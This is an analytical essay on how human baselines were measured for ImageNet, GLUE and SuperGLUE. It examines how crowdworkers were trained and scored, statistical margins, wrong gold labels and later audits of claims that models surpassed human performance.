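Recent work has tested people on easier classes and harder pictures. For years after Karpathy's contest with GoogLeNet, people recognized distorted pictures better than models did. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that this has changed. They distorted ImageNet photographs in six ways that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, such as rebuilding the picture from tiles that are themselves small photographs, or covering it with geometric shapes. Nineteen students sorted the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and earned a bonus for good scores. The best of the 58 models matched or outperformed the best of the students.

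This design removes the need to know dog breeds, and 19 people are a much better sample than five. But the students saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to answer, while Shankar and colleagues gave their annotators unlimited time. So the study supports a claim about recognising things at a glance, and more time might have helped the students with the worst distortions.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 public images. The researchers judge about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The organisers' check of the test images had suggested an error rate of about 0.3%. A third of the images now have more than one label.

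The best model that Volkov and colleagues tested scored 91.4% on the new labels, far below the 98.6% that Greedy Soups scored on the 2022 labels. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups decided what was correct. The 2022 panel judged whether each disputed answer was defensible. Volkov and colleagues drew up the list of labels first, so a defensible answer that isn't on the list counts as an error. On images with one label, their best model scored 96.9% where the old and new labels agree and 35.6% where they conflict.

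Models may do badly on the conflicting images because they learned the old mistakes, or because some of the new labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not wildlife experts, and an earlier stage of the same project also suggests that some of the new labels may be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to recheck difficult images on which the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from their labels. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. A general-purpose model was by then accurate enough to help correct the annotators' labels, although it still scored well below specialised image models on the test itself.

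Volkov and colleagues don't report how a person would score on the finished labels, so it's unclear whether 91.4% is above or below human performance. The annotators who know the classes best wrote the labels, so a fair test would need new people and another long period of training.

### The 5% figure today

Karpathy's score is still in use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, September 2026), a textbook produced largely with an AI model, gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" on ImageNet. Birchfield credits the winning model of December 2015 as the first to beat this number. This is sounder than crediting the February 2015 models, whose leads were well within the margin of error, but Birchfield does not mention that the figure describes one person.

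*Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a standard form for documenting AI tests and fills one in for ImageNet as an example. The form gives human performance as a "ceiling" of 94.9% top-5 accuracy, which is Karpathy's 5.1% error rate expressed as accuracy, though models had passed that figure a decade earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also plots top-5 accuracy on ImageNet against a human baseline and says that the best systems now meet or exceed it.

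The figure has probably lasted because it is a top-5 error rate, like the best-known results of the ImageNet competition, and so can be compared with them directly. Shankar and colleagues tested more people, trained them better and used a better measure, but their scores can't be compared directly with those results because the measure isn't top-5 error.

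## GLUE, 2018 to 2019: crowdworkers with twenty practice examples

The human score on GLUE came from crowdworkers who had much less practice than Karpathy. They saw 20 examples of each task, while the best models trained on up to 393,000. In May 2019 the crowdworkers were 3.2 points ahead, and by early July a model had passed them. The two researchers who produced the human score also tested how much the workers' lack of preparation affected it, so its weaknesses are easier to judge than those of Karpathy's score.

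### Nine tasks and one average

In 2018, Samuel Bowman of New York University and others released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combines nine datasets. Each one tests judgments about a single English sentence or a pair of sentences.

Bowman's November 2019 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, gave sample questions from GLUE. In CoLA, the system decides whether a string of words is a possible English sentence. "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is one, and "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" is not. In RTE, the system decides whether one statement follows from another. In one pair, the first statement reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the second says that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The second statement is true but doesn't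 follow from the first, so the gold label is "no entailment". WNLI tests whether the system can identify what a pronoun refers to. If Jane gave Joan candy "because she was hungry", the system has to work out that "she" is Joan.

The overall GLUE score is a macro-average, the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. Most tasks use accuracy, but CoLA uses a correlation between answers and gold labels, on which 100 is perfect agreement and guessing gets about 0.

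*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at its release to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. The Muppets are models named after *Sesame Street* characters. Google's BERT first learns from a large amount of ordinary text and then trains on labelled examples of a particular task, a step called fine-tuning. BigBird, the leader that May, was a BERT variant trained on several GLUE tasks together. Human scores already existed for some of the nine tasks, but researchers had collected them in different ways, so it was unclear how much room for improvement GLUE had left.

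### How Nangia and Bowman made the baseline

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through an online platform and used the same procedure for every task. Workers first read short instructions and answered 20 practice questions, five to a page. Each page had a "Show" button that revealed the gold labels. Workers who got less than 65% right could not go on to the main task, but the platform couldn't stop them from changing their answers after pressing the button. Nangia and Bowman meant the pass mark only to encourage a reasonable effort. They paid about $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 an hour for the main task.

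The workers then answered 500 random questions from each task's test set, or 145 in the case of WNLI, which has only 147. Five people answered each question, and their majority vote became the human answer. (In the task that asks how similar two sentences are, Nangia and Bowman averaged the five ratings.)

This standard is based on the combined votes of several workers, and Nangia and Bowman give no scores for single workers. They cite an earlier study in which crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on a public set of pronoun questions like those in WNLI. Their own panels got 95.9% on WNLI, but because the questions differed, the gap is only weak evidence of how much voting helped. Still, a model that beat the panels had probably overtaken the typical worker some time before.

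### How much one task can matter

The table gives the results for May 2019. Where GLUE uses two measures for a task, the table shows their mean.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Human baseline | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this a possible English sentence? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
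| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Does the second statement follow from the first? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
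| WNLI | Is this reading of the pronoun right? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| GLUE score | | | 87.1 | 83.9 |

People led on six of the nine tasks, but their overall lead depended on WNLI. Without it, BigBird would have been ahead, by 86.2 to 85.9. No model had yet done better on WNLI than a program that always gives the most common label. Some researchers blamed the task, which BERT's developers called "problematic". The crowdworkers' score of 95.9% suggests that the task was largely sound. Its writers had deliberately removed the statistical cues that a simple system could exploit, and it had few training examples. The models' failure was therefore real, but WNLI had fewer than 150 test questions and counted as much toward the overall score as any other task.

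*SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's successor, reports that the best score had reached 88.4 by early July. That was 1.3 points above the human baseline, although the new leader beat people on only four of the nine tasks. Most of this lead, too, may have come from one task. BigBird had beaten people by about 11 points on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. If the July model did equally well there, QQP accounted for about 1.2 points of its lead.

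The standard error of the human average, calculated task by task, is very roughly 0.6 points. The July lead was about twice that, which makes it better supported than Microsoft's lead over Karpathy in February 2015. But the calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from the choice of crowdworkers.

### What "conservative" meant

*Human vs. Muppet* calls its baseline a "conservative estimate" of human performance in its subtitle, meaning that the estimate is probably too low. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether models still had room to improve, and a low estimate is the cautious choice for that purpose. If hurriedly trained crowdworkers beat the best model, better-prepared people would presumably beat it by more.

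Once a model passes the human baseline, a low estimate of human performance is no longer cautious, because it makes superhuman performance easier to claim. The 87.1 was good evidence in May that people could still outscore the models, but in July it was much weaker evidence for superhuman performance. *SuperGLUE* uses the careful phrase "non-expert human performance", and Bowman's chart of GLUE scores labels the human result "Human Crowdworkers".

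Nangia and Bowman also described their procedure in enough detail for others to judge it, including the pay and the wording of the instructions. Some human baselines lack this information. In *All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Bowman later pointed out that the paper on BIG-Bench, another set of language tasks, warned against taking its human averages very seriously. He added that the paper did not fully explain who the people were or how they had been told to approach tasks that needed special skills.

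### The Quora pairs

The crowdworkers fell furthest behind the models on the Quora task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman print 25 pairs, and it is hard to find a rule that fits the gold labels. The labels treat a question about the "best and affordable resorts in Goa" as equivalent to one about "affordable and safe beach resorts in Goa". They also treat asking how to know if you're in love as equivalent to asking how to tell love from mere attraction. But they separate a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens free university education from one about which countries offer Indian students free education.

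GLUE scores this task partly by F1, which measures how well a system finds the matching pairs:

F1 = 2 × matches found / (2 × matches found + errors).

F1 counts both missed matches and false alarms as errors, but leaves out pairs correctly judged not to match. The workers' votes were right on 80.4% of the 500 pairs, leaving 98 errors, and their F1 was 59.5%. Both figures fit if they found 72 matches, since (2 × 72)/(2 × 72 + 98) = 0.595. BigBird's F1 was 72.7%, about 13 points higher.

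Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing concise instructions that fit the labels. They had no access to the material the dataset's creators had used, and couldn't work out simple rules from the examples. The models had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn from, while the workers had 20. Nangia and Bowman thought people might also have learned the pattern with more examples, but didn't test this.

### Questions on which all five workers agreed

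To see how much unclear instructions had lowered the workers' scores, Nangia and Bowman looked at the questions on which all five workers agreed. They expected this to filter out questions that the instructions left unclear and questions that were difficult in themselves. BERT had learned from large training sets instead of the instructions, so it should benefit only from the removal of the difficult ones. GLUE's organisers scored BERT on the same questions, with its developers' agreement.

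The human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. People still scored below BERT on the Quora pairs, but by 3.9 F1 points instead of 12.6. On MRPC, the other task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, they went from behind BERT to slightly ahead.

The wider human lead is weaker evidence than it appears, because choosing questions by human agreement favours people even when the instructions are clear. When five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time, because five people rarely make the same mistake by chance. A model whose errors were unrelated to theirs would score no higher on the selected questions. A fairer comparison would also have dropped the questions on which BERT was least confident.

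On the Quora pairs where all five workers agreed, their answer contradicted the gold label 10.6% of the time. Independent mistakes can't easily explain this. For the workers' majority vote to be right 80.4% of the time, each worker would need to be right about 68% of the time, and their unanimous answers would then be wrong only about 2.5% of the time. The workers evidently shared a view of what makes two questions equivalent, and the labels often didn't follow it. BERT matched the labels on 92.5% of the same pairs, so most of the labels did follow some pattern that a system could learn. Much of the models' advantage on this task probably came from learning Quora's labels better rather than understanding the questions better.

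### Linguistics students on CoLA

CoLA is the only task on which Nangia and Bowman could compare their crowdworkers with experts. Five linguistics PhD students had judged 200 sentences for the dataset's creators, and their majority vote scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. BigBird scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and nearly six below the students. Nangia and Bowman took this as further evidence that their baseline was too low.

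The gap of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance, since the two groups judged different samples and one sample had only 200 sentences. The groups also may not have had quite the same task. Nangia and Bowman asked the crowdworkers whether the speaker of each sentence was a native speaker of English, and gave "The problem perceives easily" as an example of a sentence that might come from someone who wasn't. That question makes sense for people with no training in linguistics, but it doesn't exactly match what the labels record. The sentences come from books and articles on linguistics, whose writers used them as evidence for theories of grammar. PhD students in linguistics have read many such works, and part of their advantage may have been knowing what linguists usually say about such sentences.

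### Learning from fallible labels

Human performance need not be a ceiling for a model trained on human answers. Cunningham (2023) raises the question in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, noting that AI caught up with people on many benchmarks largely by learning to predict what they would do. A simple case shows how such a model could do better than people.

Suppose each gold label on a set of yes-or-no questions comes from one annotator, who is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Another person of the same ability matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

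0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The majority vote of five such people is right 94.2% of the time and matches the label about 76.5% of the time. A model can do better than both the single annotator and the panel if it is trained on enough labelled examples for the random mistakes to cancel out. If it learns to give the right answer every time, it will match 80% of the labels, which is 12 points more than the single annotator and 3.5 more than the panel. It really would be better than they are at answering the questions.

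Labels can also contain consistent habits, as the Quora labels seem to. A model learns these the same way it learns right answers, and its GLUE score rises in either case, so the score can't be used to tell which it has learned.

### Whether the training should have been equal

Nangia and Bowman tried to bring BERT's conditions closer to the crowdworkers' by fine-tuning it on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples of each task. The table shows the overall result and the three tasks on which the fully trained BERT had beaten people.

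| | Crowdworkers, 20 examples | BERT, all examples | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 80.7 |
| QQP (F1) | 59.5 | 72.1 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 91.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |

With 1,000 training examples per task, BERT fell behind the crowdworkers on all nine tasks, although on eight of them it still had 50 times as many examples as they did. The ninth, WNLI, has only 634. BERT's lead on three of the tasks thus depended on its larger training sets.

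It is less clear that the smaller training sets made the comparison fair. An adult crowdworker has used language for decades and needs the 20 examples only to learn which judgment the researchers want. The workers also had written instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, which told them, for some tasks, that the labels were evenly balanced. BERT had neither, but it had already been trained on ordinary text, including English Wikipedia, so it wasn't learning English from the 1,000 examples either. There is no obvious way to measure a person's experience of a language against a model's, and no number of examples would make the two sides equal.

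The appropriate conditions depend on the claim. Bowman described the goal of this research as a model that already understands English when it begins a new task and needs only enough examples to define the possible answers. The crowdworkers are a good standard for that goal because they learned the tasks in roughly this way, and in 2019 BERT was far behind them. But a company that wants to find duplicate questions and has 364,000 labelled pairs would use all of its data, and the right human comparison would be an experienced moderator who knows the site's policy.

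The July 2019 claim fits neither case well, because it compared fully trained models with crowdworkers who had done only twenty practice examples. Shankar and colleagues later avoided this problem on ImageNet by training their annotators for two months. The nearest equivalent in *Human vs. Muppet* is the linguistics students' CoLA result, which covers 200 sentences from a single task.

In his talk, Bowman considered limiting the training data in future benchmarks. He expected this to encourage models with better general knowledge of language, but warned that it might not match the conditions researchers care about. In 2019 Nangia and Bowman thought people's advantage over models was clearest in learning from small training sets. They recommended that future tests concentrate on this, and with several colleagues they had already built one that did, SuperGLUE. Models have since overcome much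 of this disadvantage, and current ones can do tasks like GLUE's from a written instruction, with no labelled examples.

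## SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021: how the baseline was built and passed

SuperGLUE's developers wanted a test that models would not pass as quickly as they had passed GLUE. In 2019 their best version of BERT scored 71.5, and their human baseline was 89.8. Two models passed the baseline in January 2021 by half a point or less, and their lead depended on one of the eight tasks. The baseline is an average of results from five studies that tested different kinds of people in different ways.

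### Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets

*SuperGLUE* reports that the benchmark's developers asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and the best models of the time could not. They kept eight, including RTE and a version of the pronoun task from GLUE.

| Task | What the system decides | Example | Training examples |
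|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a search-engine query yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage? | "is barq's root beer a pepsi product" (no) | 9,427 |
| CB | Does a writer or speaker believe a statement they mention? | Someone who "didn't know she had a sense of humor" now believes she has one. | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two options is the likelier cause or effect? | A body casts a shadow because the sun was rising, not because someone cut the grass. | 400 |
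| MultiRC | Which of the suggested answers to a question about a paragraph are right? | A sick friend turns up at Susan's party, so "Yes, she recovered" is right. | 5,100 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news story fills the gap in a sentence? | A lawsuit claims that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound like another song, "Taurus". | 101,000 |
| RTE | Does the second statement follow from the first? | A decision to move to London implies a decision to move to England. | 2,500 |
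| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two contexts? | "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows" (no) | 6,000 |
| WSC | Does a pronoun refer to a particular noun? | If a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam", "it" is not the ball. | 554 |

The SuperGLUE score is a macro-average of the eight. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two measures, which the developers average first.

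SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the score. One has 1,104 sentence pairs that test particular features of language, such as double negation, and crowdworkers got 88% of a sample right. The other, Winogender, tests for gender bias with pairs of questions that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It measures accuracy as well as how often a system gives both questions in a pair the same answer, because a system that gave every question the same answer would look perfectly unbiased on the second measure alone.

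The developers chose tasks in a way that made the human baseline harder to beat. They tested crowdworkers and BERT on many of the proposed tasks, and rejected those on which BERT was ahead or close behind. On PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%. On spotting insincere Quora questions, BERT was ahead by half a point. The developers called these human scores "admittedly conservative" and said they depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. So a task was unlikely to get into SuperGLUE if crowdworkers had done badly on it, for whatever reason.

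### Where the 89.8 came from

The developers collected new human scores for four of the eight tasks and took the other four from earlier papers.

| Task | Who answered | Questions | How the answers became a score | Hourly pay | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | crowdworkers | 100 | majority vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 |
| CB | crowdworkers | 100 | majority vote of five | $23.75 | 97.4 |
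| COPA | crowdworkers | 100 | majority vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| WSC | crowdworkers | all 146 | majority vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| RTE | GLUE's crowdworkers | 500 | majority vote of five | $17 | 93.6 |
| MultiRC | four native speakers | uncertain | four people's decisions combined | not stated | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | crowdworkers | all 10,000 | one person per question | $3.60 | 91.5 |
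| WiC | four annotators | 100 each | mean of four individual scores | not stated | 80.0 |
| Average | | | | | 89.8 |

For the four new scores, the developers adapted Nangia and Bowman's GLUE procedure. Workers practised on up to 30 examples and checked each answer against the gold label. Those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could go on to the main task. The baseline for these tasks therefore comes from the better half of the workers. They voted in groups of five and were paid at a higher rate than GLUE's workers.

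CB's questions also favoured people. The developers used only examples on which the dataset's original annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time, which removes many of the questions that people find unclear. The crowdworkers practised on the harder, low-agreement examples and then got 98.9% of the test questions right. (Their score in the table is lower because CB's other measure gives equal weight to the rarest of its three answers.)

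The MultiRC score comes from Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*. They hired four native English speakers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and averaged their decisions about each suggested answer. Declerck and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. The score of 66.9 is low partly because one of its two measures counts a question as correct only if every suggested answer is judged correctly. People scored 51.9 on that measure and 81.8 on the other, which treats each suggested answer separately. A question averages between five and six suggested answers, so someone who judged each of them correctly 89% of the time would get a whole question right only a little over half the time.

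It is unclear how many questions the four people answered. Declerck and colleagues count the whole test set of 166 items, but *SuperGLUE* notes that the human result comes from an earlier release with only part of that set. The 166 items are probably paragraphs with several questions each, although *SuperGLUE* calls them questions. If they were single questions, the 1,800 answers it lists would average nearly 11 per question, about twice the average that Khashabi and colleagues report.

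### One person at a time

The WiC and ReCoRD scores measure individuals, while the other six measure groups. The 89.8 therefore mixes an individual standard with an aggregate one.

For *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) gave four annotators 100 questions each. The annotators scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and the average became the human baseline. The acknowledgements list two people who helped with this evaluation, so the annotators were probably colleagues, not crowdworkers. None was a professional lexicographer.

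The gold labels depend on whether a dictionary or similar resource lists two uses of a word under the same meaning, but the annotators didn't see its list of meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados write that seeing the definitions would have raised human scores substantially. They had already removed pairs with very fine distinctions, on which two annotators scored 56% and 58%, little better than guessing. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out that models don't see a list of meanings either, so they have to work out how finely to divide meanings. But a model can learn this from thousands of labelled pairs, and the four annotators had no comparable training.

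A vote would probably have raised the WiC score. Two of the annotators answered the same 50 questions and agreed on 80% of them. If each was right on 80%, they were both wrong on about 10%, compared with 4% if their mistakes had been independent. This is close to the earlier example, in which five annotators all missed the same tenth of the questions and their majority vote scored 89.0%. Using 89 for WiC would raise the SuperGLUE human average to 90.9, above both models that passed the baseline in January 2021. Fifty questions are too few to rely on this figure, but a WiC score of just over 84 would have kept people ahead of both models.

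ReCoRD had by far the largest human sample. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected answers from 2,257 crowdworkers and blocked those who got fewer than 20% right. The human score comes from comparing one worker's answer with the gold label for each of the 10,000 test questions. Zhang and colleagues report paying workers $3.60 an hour to check the questions at an earlier stage, but don't mention a separate rate for the answers that produced the score.

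Such low pay may have reduced people's effort, as Declerck and colleagues suggest, but the choice of questions strongly favoured them. Zhang and colleagues first discarded every question that a good 2018 model could answer. Workers then answered about half of the remaining questions correctly. The test set includes only questions that two workers had already got right, so a third would probably do well on them. The workers' remaining errors were often on questions where two names fitted equally well unless the reader already knew about the events. A model trained on a lot of news may have an advantage on those questions.

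### The announcements of January 2021

In early January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. One copy of DeBERTa scored 89.9, and an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several copies, scored 90.3. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed the human baseline, with 90.2. VentureBeat reported that these were the first two models to pass it, and that Google had not yet explained how its model worked.

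The single model led by only 0.1 points. Each of the 100 BoolQ questions counts for an eighth of a point in the human average, so one more correct majority answer from the crowdworkers would have brought them level with the single model, and a total of four more would have tied them with the ensemble. Comparing an ensemble with this baseline was reasonable because most of the human scores also combined several people's answers, unlike Karpathy's on ImageNet.

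Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but added that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. It explained that people can use what they learned on earlier tasks to do a new one with few or no examples. The human baseline partly reflects this ability, since the crowdworkers, like GLUE's, learned from far fewer examples than the models did.

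Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's developers, told VentureBeat that its datasets had been among the hardest of their kind freely available two years earlier. He credited the result to advances such as learning from unlabelled text, and saw no reason to think SuperGLUE would detect much further progress. VentureBeat does not quote him as saying that models now understood language as well as people do. Stanford's AI Index (2021) cautioned that models had passed the human average across the whole set, which did not mean they had passed people on every task.

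### MultiRC and the other seven tasks

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) lists the scores for each task, so readers can see which tasks produced the lead.

| Task | Human baseline | DeBERTa ensemble | T5 + Meena | DeBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 91.3 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | 97.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 76.0 | 75.7 | +9.1 |
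| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.9 | −2.5 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | 90.2 | +0.5 |
| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | −0.7 |

DeBERTa and T5 + Meena each beat the human baseline on three tasks and lost to it on five. MultiRC added about 1.1 points to DeBERTa's average lead, which was less than half that size. Without MultiRC, the human baseline would have been ahead of DeBERTa by 0.7 points and of T5 + Meena by 0.8.

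This doesn't justify leaving MultiRC out, because choosing which tasks to drop after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking. Without WSC, for example, DeBERTa's lead would have grown from 0.5 to 1.2 points. But MultiRC's human score is one of the least well documented among the eight tasks, and some of its gold labels are wrong, so MultiRC is weak support for a claim about language understanding in general.

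DeBERTa's lead on ReCoRD is much better supported, because chance is unlikely to explain a lead over 10,000 questions and the choice of questions favoured people. It shows that DeBERTa was more accurate than a typical crowdworker answering alone. A vote of five workers might have done better than DeBERTa, but nobody tested this.

People's best-supported lead was on WSC, where their votes were right on all 146 questions and DeBERTa missed six. If people and DeBERTa had been equally likely to be the one that got each of those six right, the same side would have got all six about 3% of the time. The COPA result is weaker evidence. People got all 100 of their questions right, but a group exactly as accurate as DeBERTa would have done the same about one time in five.

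### How precise the human average is

The standard error of the human average can be estimated by treating each task score as a proportion of independent questions answered correctly, and the eight tasks as independent of one another. On BoolQ this gives √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or 3.1 points. The same calculation gives 1.6 points for CB, 0.3 for ReCoRD, 1.1 for RTE and 2.1 for WiC, whose annotators answered 350 different questions between them. For MultiRC it gives 3.7 points if its 166 paragraphs count as the independent units. COPA and WSC, with perfect human scores, contribute nothing. The standard error of the average is then

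√(3.1² + 1.6² + 0.3² + 1.1² + 2.1² + 3.7²)/8 ≈ 0.7 points.

This figure is rough because some of the scores aren't simple proportions. If MultiRC's 1,800 test items were separate questions and people's answers were independent, the figure would be about 0.55. Allowing for likely errors on COPA and WSC would raise it slightly. None of these figures includes the uncertainty from the choice of people.

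DeBERTa's lead of 0.5 points is smaller than one standard error of the human average, even before allowing for uncertainty in DeBERTa's own score, so it doesn't show that DeBERTa would beat the same people on a new set of similar questions. The people's lead of 0.7 points without MultiRC is also weak evidence, because the standard error of their average on the other seven tasks is about 0.6. On this evidence, DeBERTa and the people who answered the baseline questions were about equally accurate overall, with different strengths.

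### Other ways of averaging

Shavrina and Malykh argue that the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine scores that use different measures and come from test sets of very different sizes. They recalculated the rankings with the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores) and the harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals). Both penalise uneven results. For scores of 50 and 100, the ordinary average is 75, the geometric mean is 70.7 and the harmonic mean is 66.7.

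People return to first place on SuperGLUE under both new averages, with a geometric mean of 88.7 to DeBERTa's 87.6 and a harmonic mean of 88.0 to DeBERTa's 86.9. Shavrina and Malykh conclude that models had not yet reached the human level.

However, their new averages include the two diagnostic sets, which the official score leaves out. People were far ahead on both, by about 10 points on the sentence pairs and 6 on Winogender. The ordinary average of all ten results also puts people first, by 89.4 to 88.3, so the change of ranking comes from adding the diagnostic sets. On the eight scored tasks alone, the new averages actually favour DeBERTa more:

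| Average of the eight scored tasks | Human baseline | DeBERTa ensemble | DeBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 90.3 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 | 1.2 |

The lead grows because these averages give low scores more influence, and people had the lowest single score, 66.9 on MultiRC. The overall result therefore depends even more on MultiRC, which has one of the most doubtful human baselines. Using these averages also doesn't correct for the small human samples. Shavrina and Malykh noticed that researchers had obtained the human scores in very different ways, but did not address that problem in their study.

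There is still a case for counting the diagnostic sets. SuperGLUE's developers included them to test features of language that models found difficult, and DeBERTa's deficit on them suggests it still had trouble with some of those features. But the two sets were never part of the official score, and model developers had less reason to prepare their models for them.

### The leaderboard in 2023

By the time Declerck and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. The top model, VEGA v2, beat the human baseline on five of the eight scored tasks: CB, RTE and the three on which DeBERTa had led.

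VEGA v2's lead no longer depended on MultiRC. On the other seven tasks, using the one measure per task that Declerck and colleagues list, VEGA v2 averages 93.6 and people average 92.9. That lead is only about one standard error of the human average, and more than half of it comes from CB, where people answered 100 questions. On the unscored sentence pairs, VEGA v2 did no better than guessing. VEGA v2's developers probably made no serious attempt at the two diagnostic sets, because its results on both resemble those of a very simple program that SuperGLUE's developers included for comparison.

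The crowdworkers had perfect scores on COPA and WSC, so models could at best equal them. The top five models came within 2 points on COPA and within about 4 on WSC. Progress on WiC had stopped. The top five scored between 77.1% and 77.7%, about the same as DeBERTa two years earlier and still below the four annotators' 80%. Disputed WiC labels may explain why the scores stayed so close together, since a better understanding of English does not help a model predict a wrong label.

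## Audits of human baselines and proposed standards, 2021 to 2026

In 2023, Declerck and colleagues examined how the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD were obtained. WiC's disputed labels were one part of their wider case against human baselines. By that year the human baseline had fallen to 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard, 30th on SQuAD 2.0, and 21st on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, though some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

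### Different conditions for people and models

The most glaring problem, according to Declerck and colleagues, is that researchers scored people and models on different questions. By their count, people answered the full test set for only three of SuperGLUE's ten parts (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets), and between 3% and 40% of the questions for each of the other seven. They list this among the factors that make the comparison unfair to people, but testing people on a random sample of questions only makes the human score less precise.

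Their objection to mixing averages with majority votes is stronger, because the choice between the two can determine whether people or models score higher. Scoring people by majority vote on WiC would probably have kept them ahead of both models that passed the human baseline in January 2021.

They also suspect that low pay reduced people's effort on tasks other than ReCoRD. They think pay on MultiRC, which is unknown, might explain why people got 18.2% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. ReCoRD's workers, answering alone, scored higher than the majority vote of BoolQ's much better-paid workers. The two tasks differ too much for this to show that pay doesn't matter. Only a new test with better-paid people could settle the question.

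Declerck and colleagues discuss only factors that favour models. SuperGLUE's developers also made choices that favoured people, such as rejecting tasks on which crowdworkers had done badly. It's hard to tell which set of factors affected the final scores more.

### Wrong and doubtful labels

The evidence of wrong gold labels is easier to check. One MultiRC paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81. The answers "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct, while "81" and "80" are labeled incorrect. A careful reader would therefore lose credit on two of the four answers and get no credit for the question on MultiRC's stricter measure. Another paragraph says that the psychologist Albert Bandura was born in 1925 and won an award at 82. The right year for the award is 2007, but 2002, the year of a survey the paragraph mentions, is also labeled correct.

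One pair of sentences in WiC describes a senator who received criticism from his opponent and a politician who received criticism for a controversial stance. The gold label is that "criticism" has different meanings in the two. Declerck and colleagues point out that both uses have the same meaning in WordNet, one of the dictionaries that supplied WiC's examples.

Some of their other corrections are doubtful. They object to the answer "yes" to a BoolQ question about whether a redback spider's bite can kill, because they find no evidence for it in the passage. But according to the passage, nobody has died directly from a bite since an antivenom became available in 1956, which suggests that people had died before then.

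Declerck and colleagues found these examples by reading through the datasets, concentrating on tasks with suspiciously low human scores. They don't estimate what share of the labels is wrong, so their examples can't show how many points people lost. A random wrong label also lowers a model's score as much as a person's, so wrong labels change the comparison only if the model can predict them.

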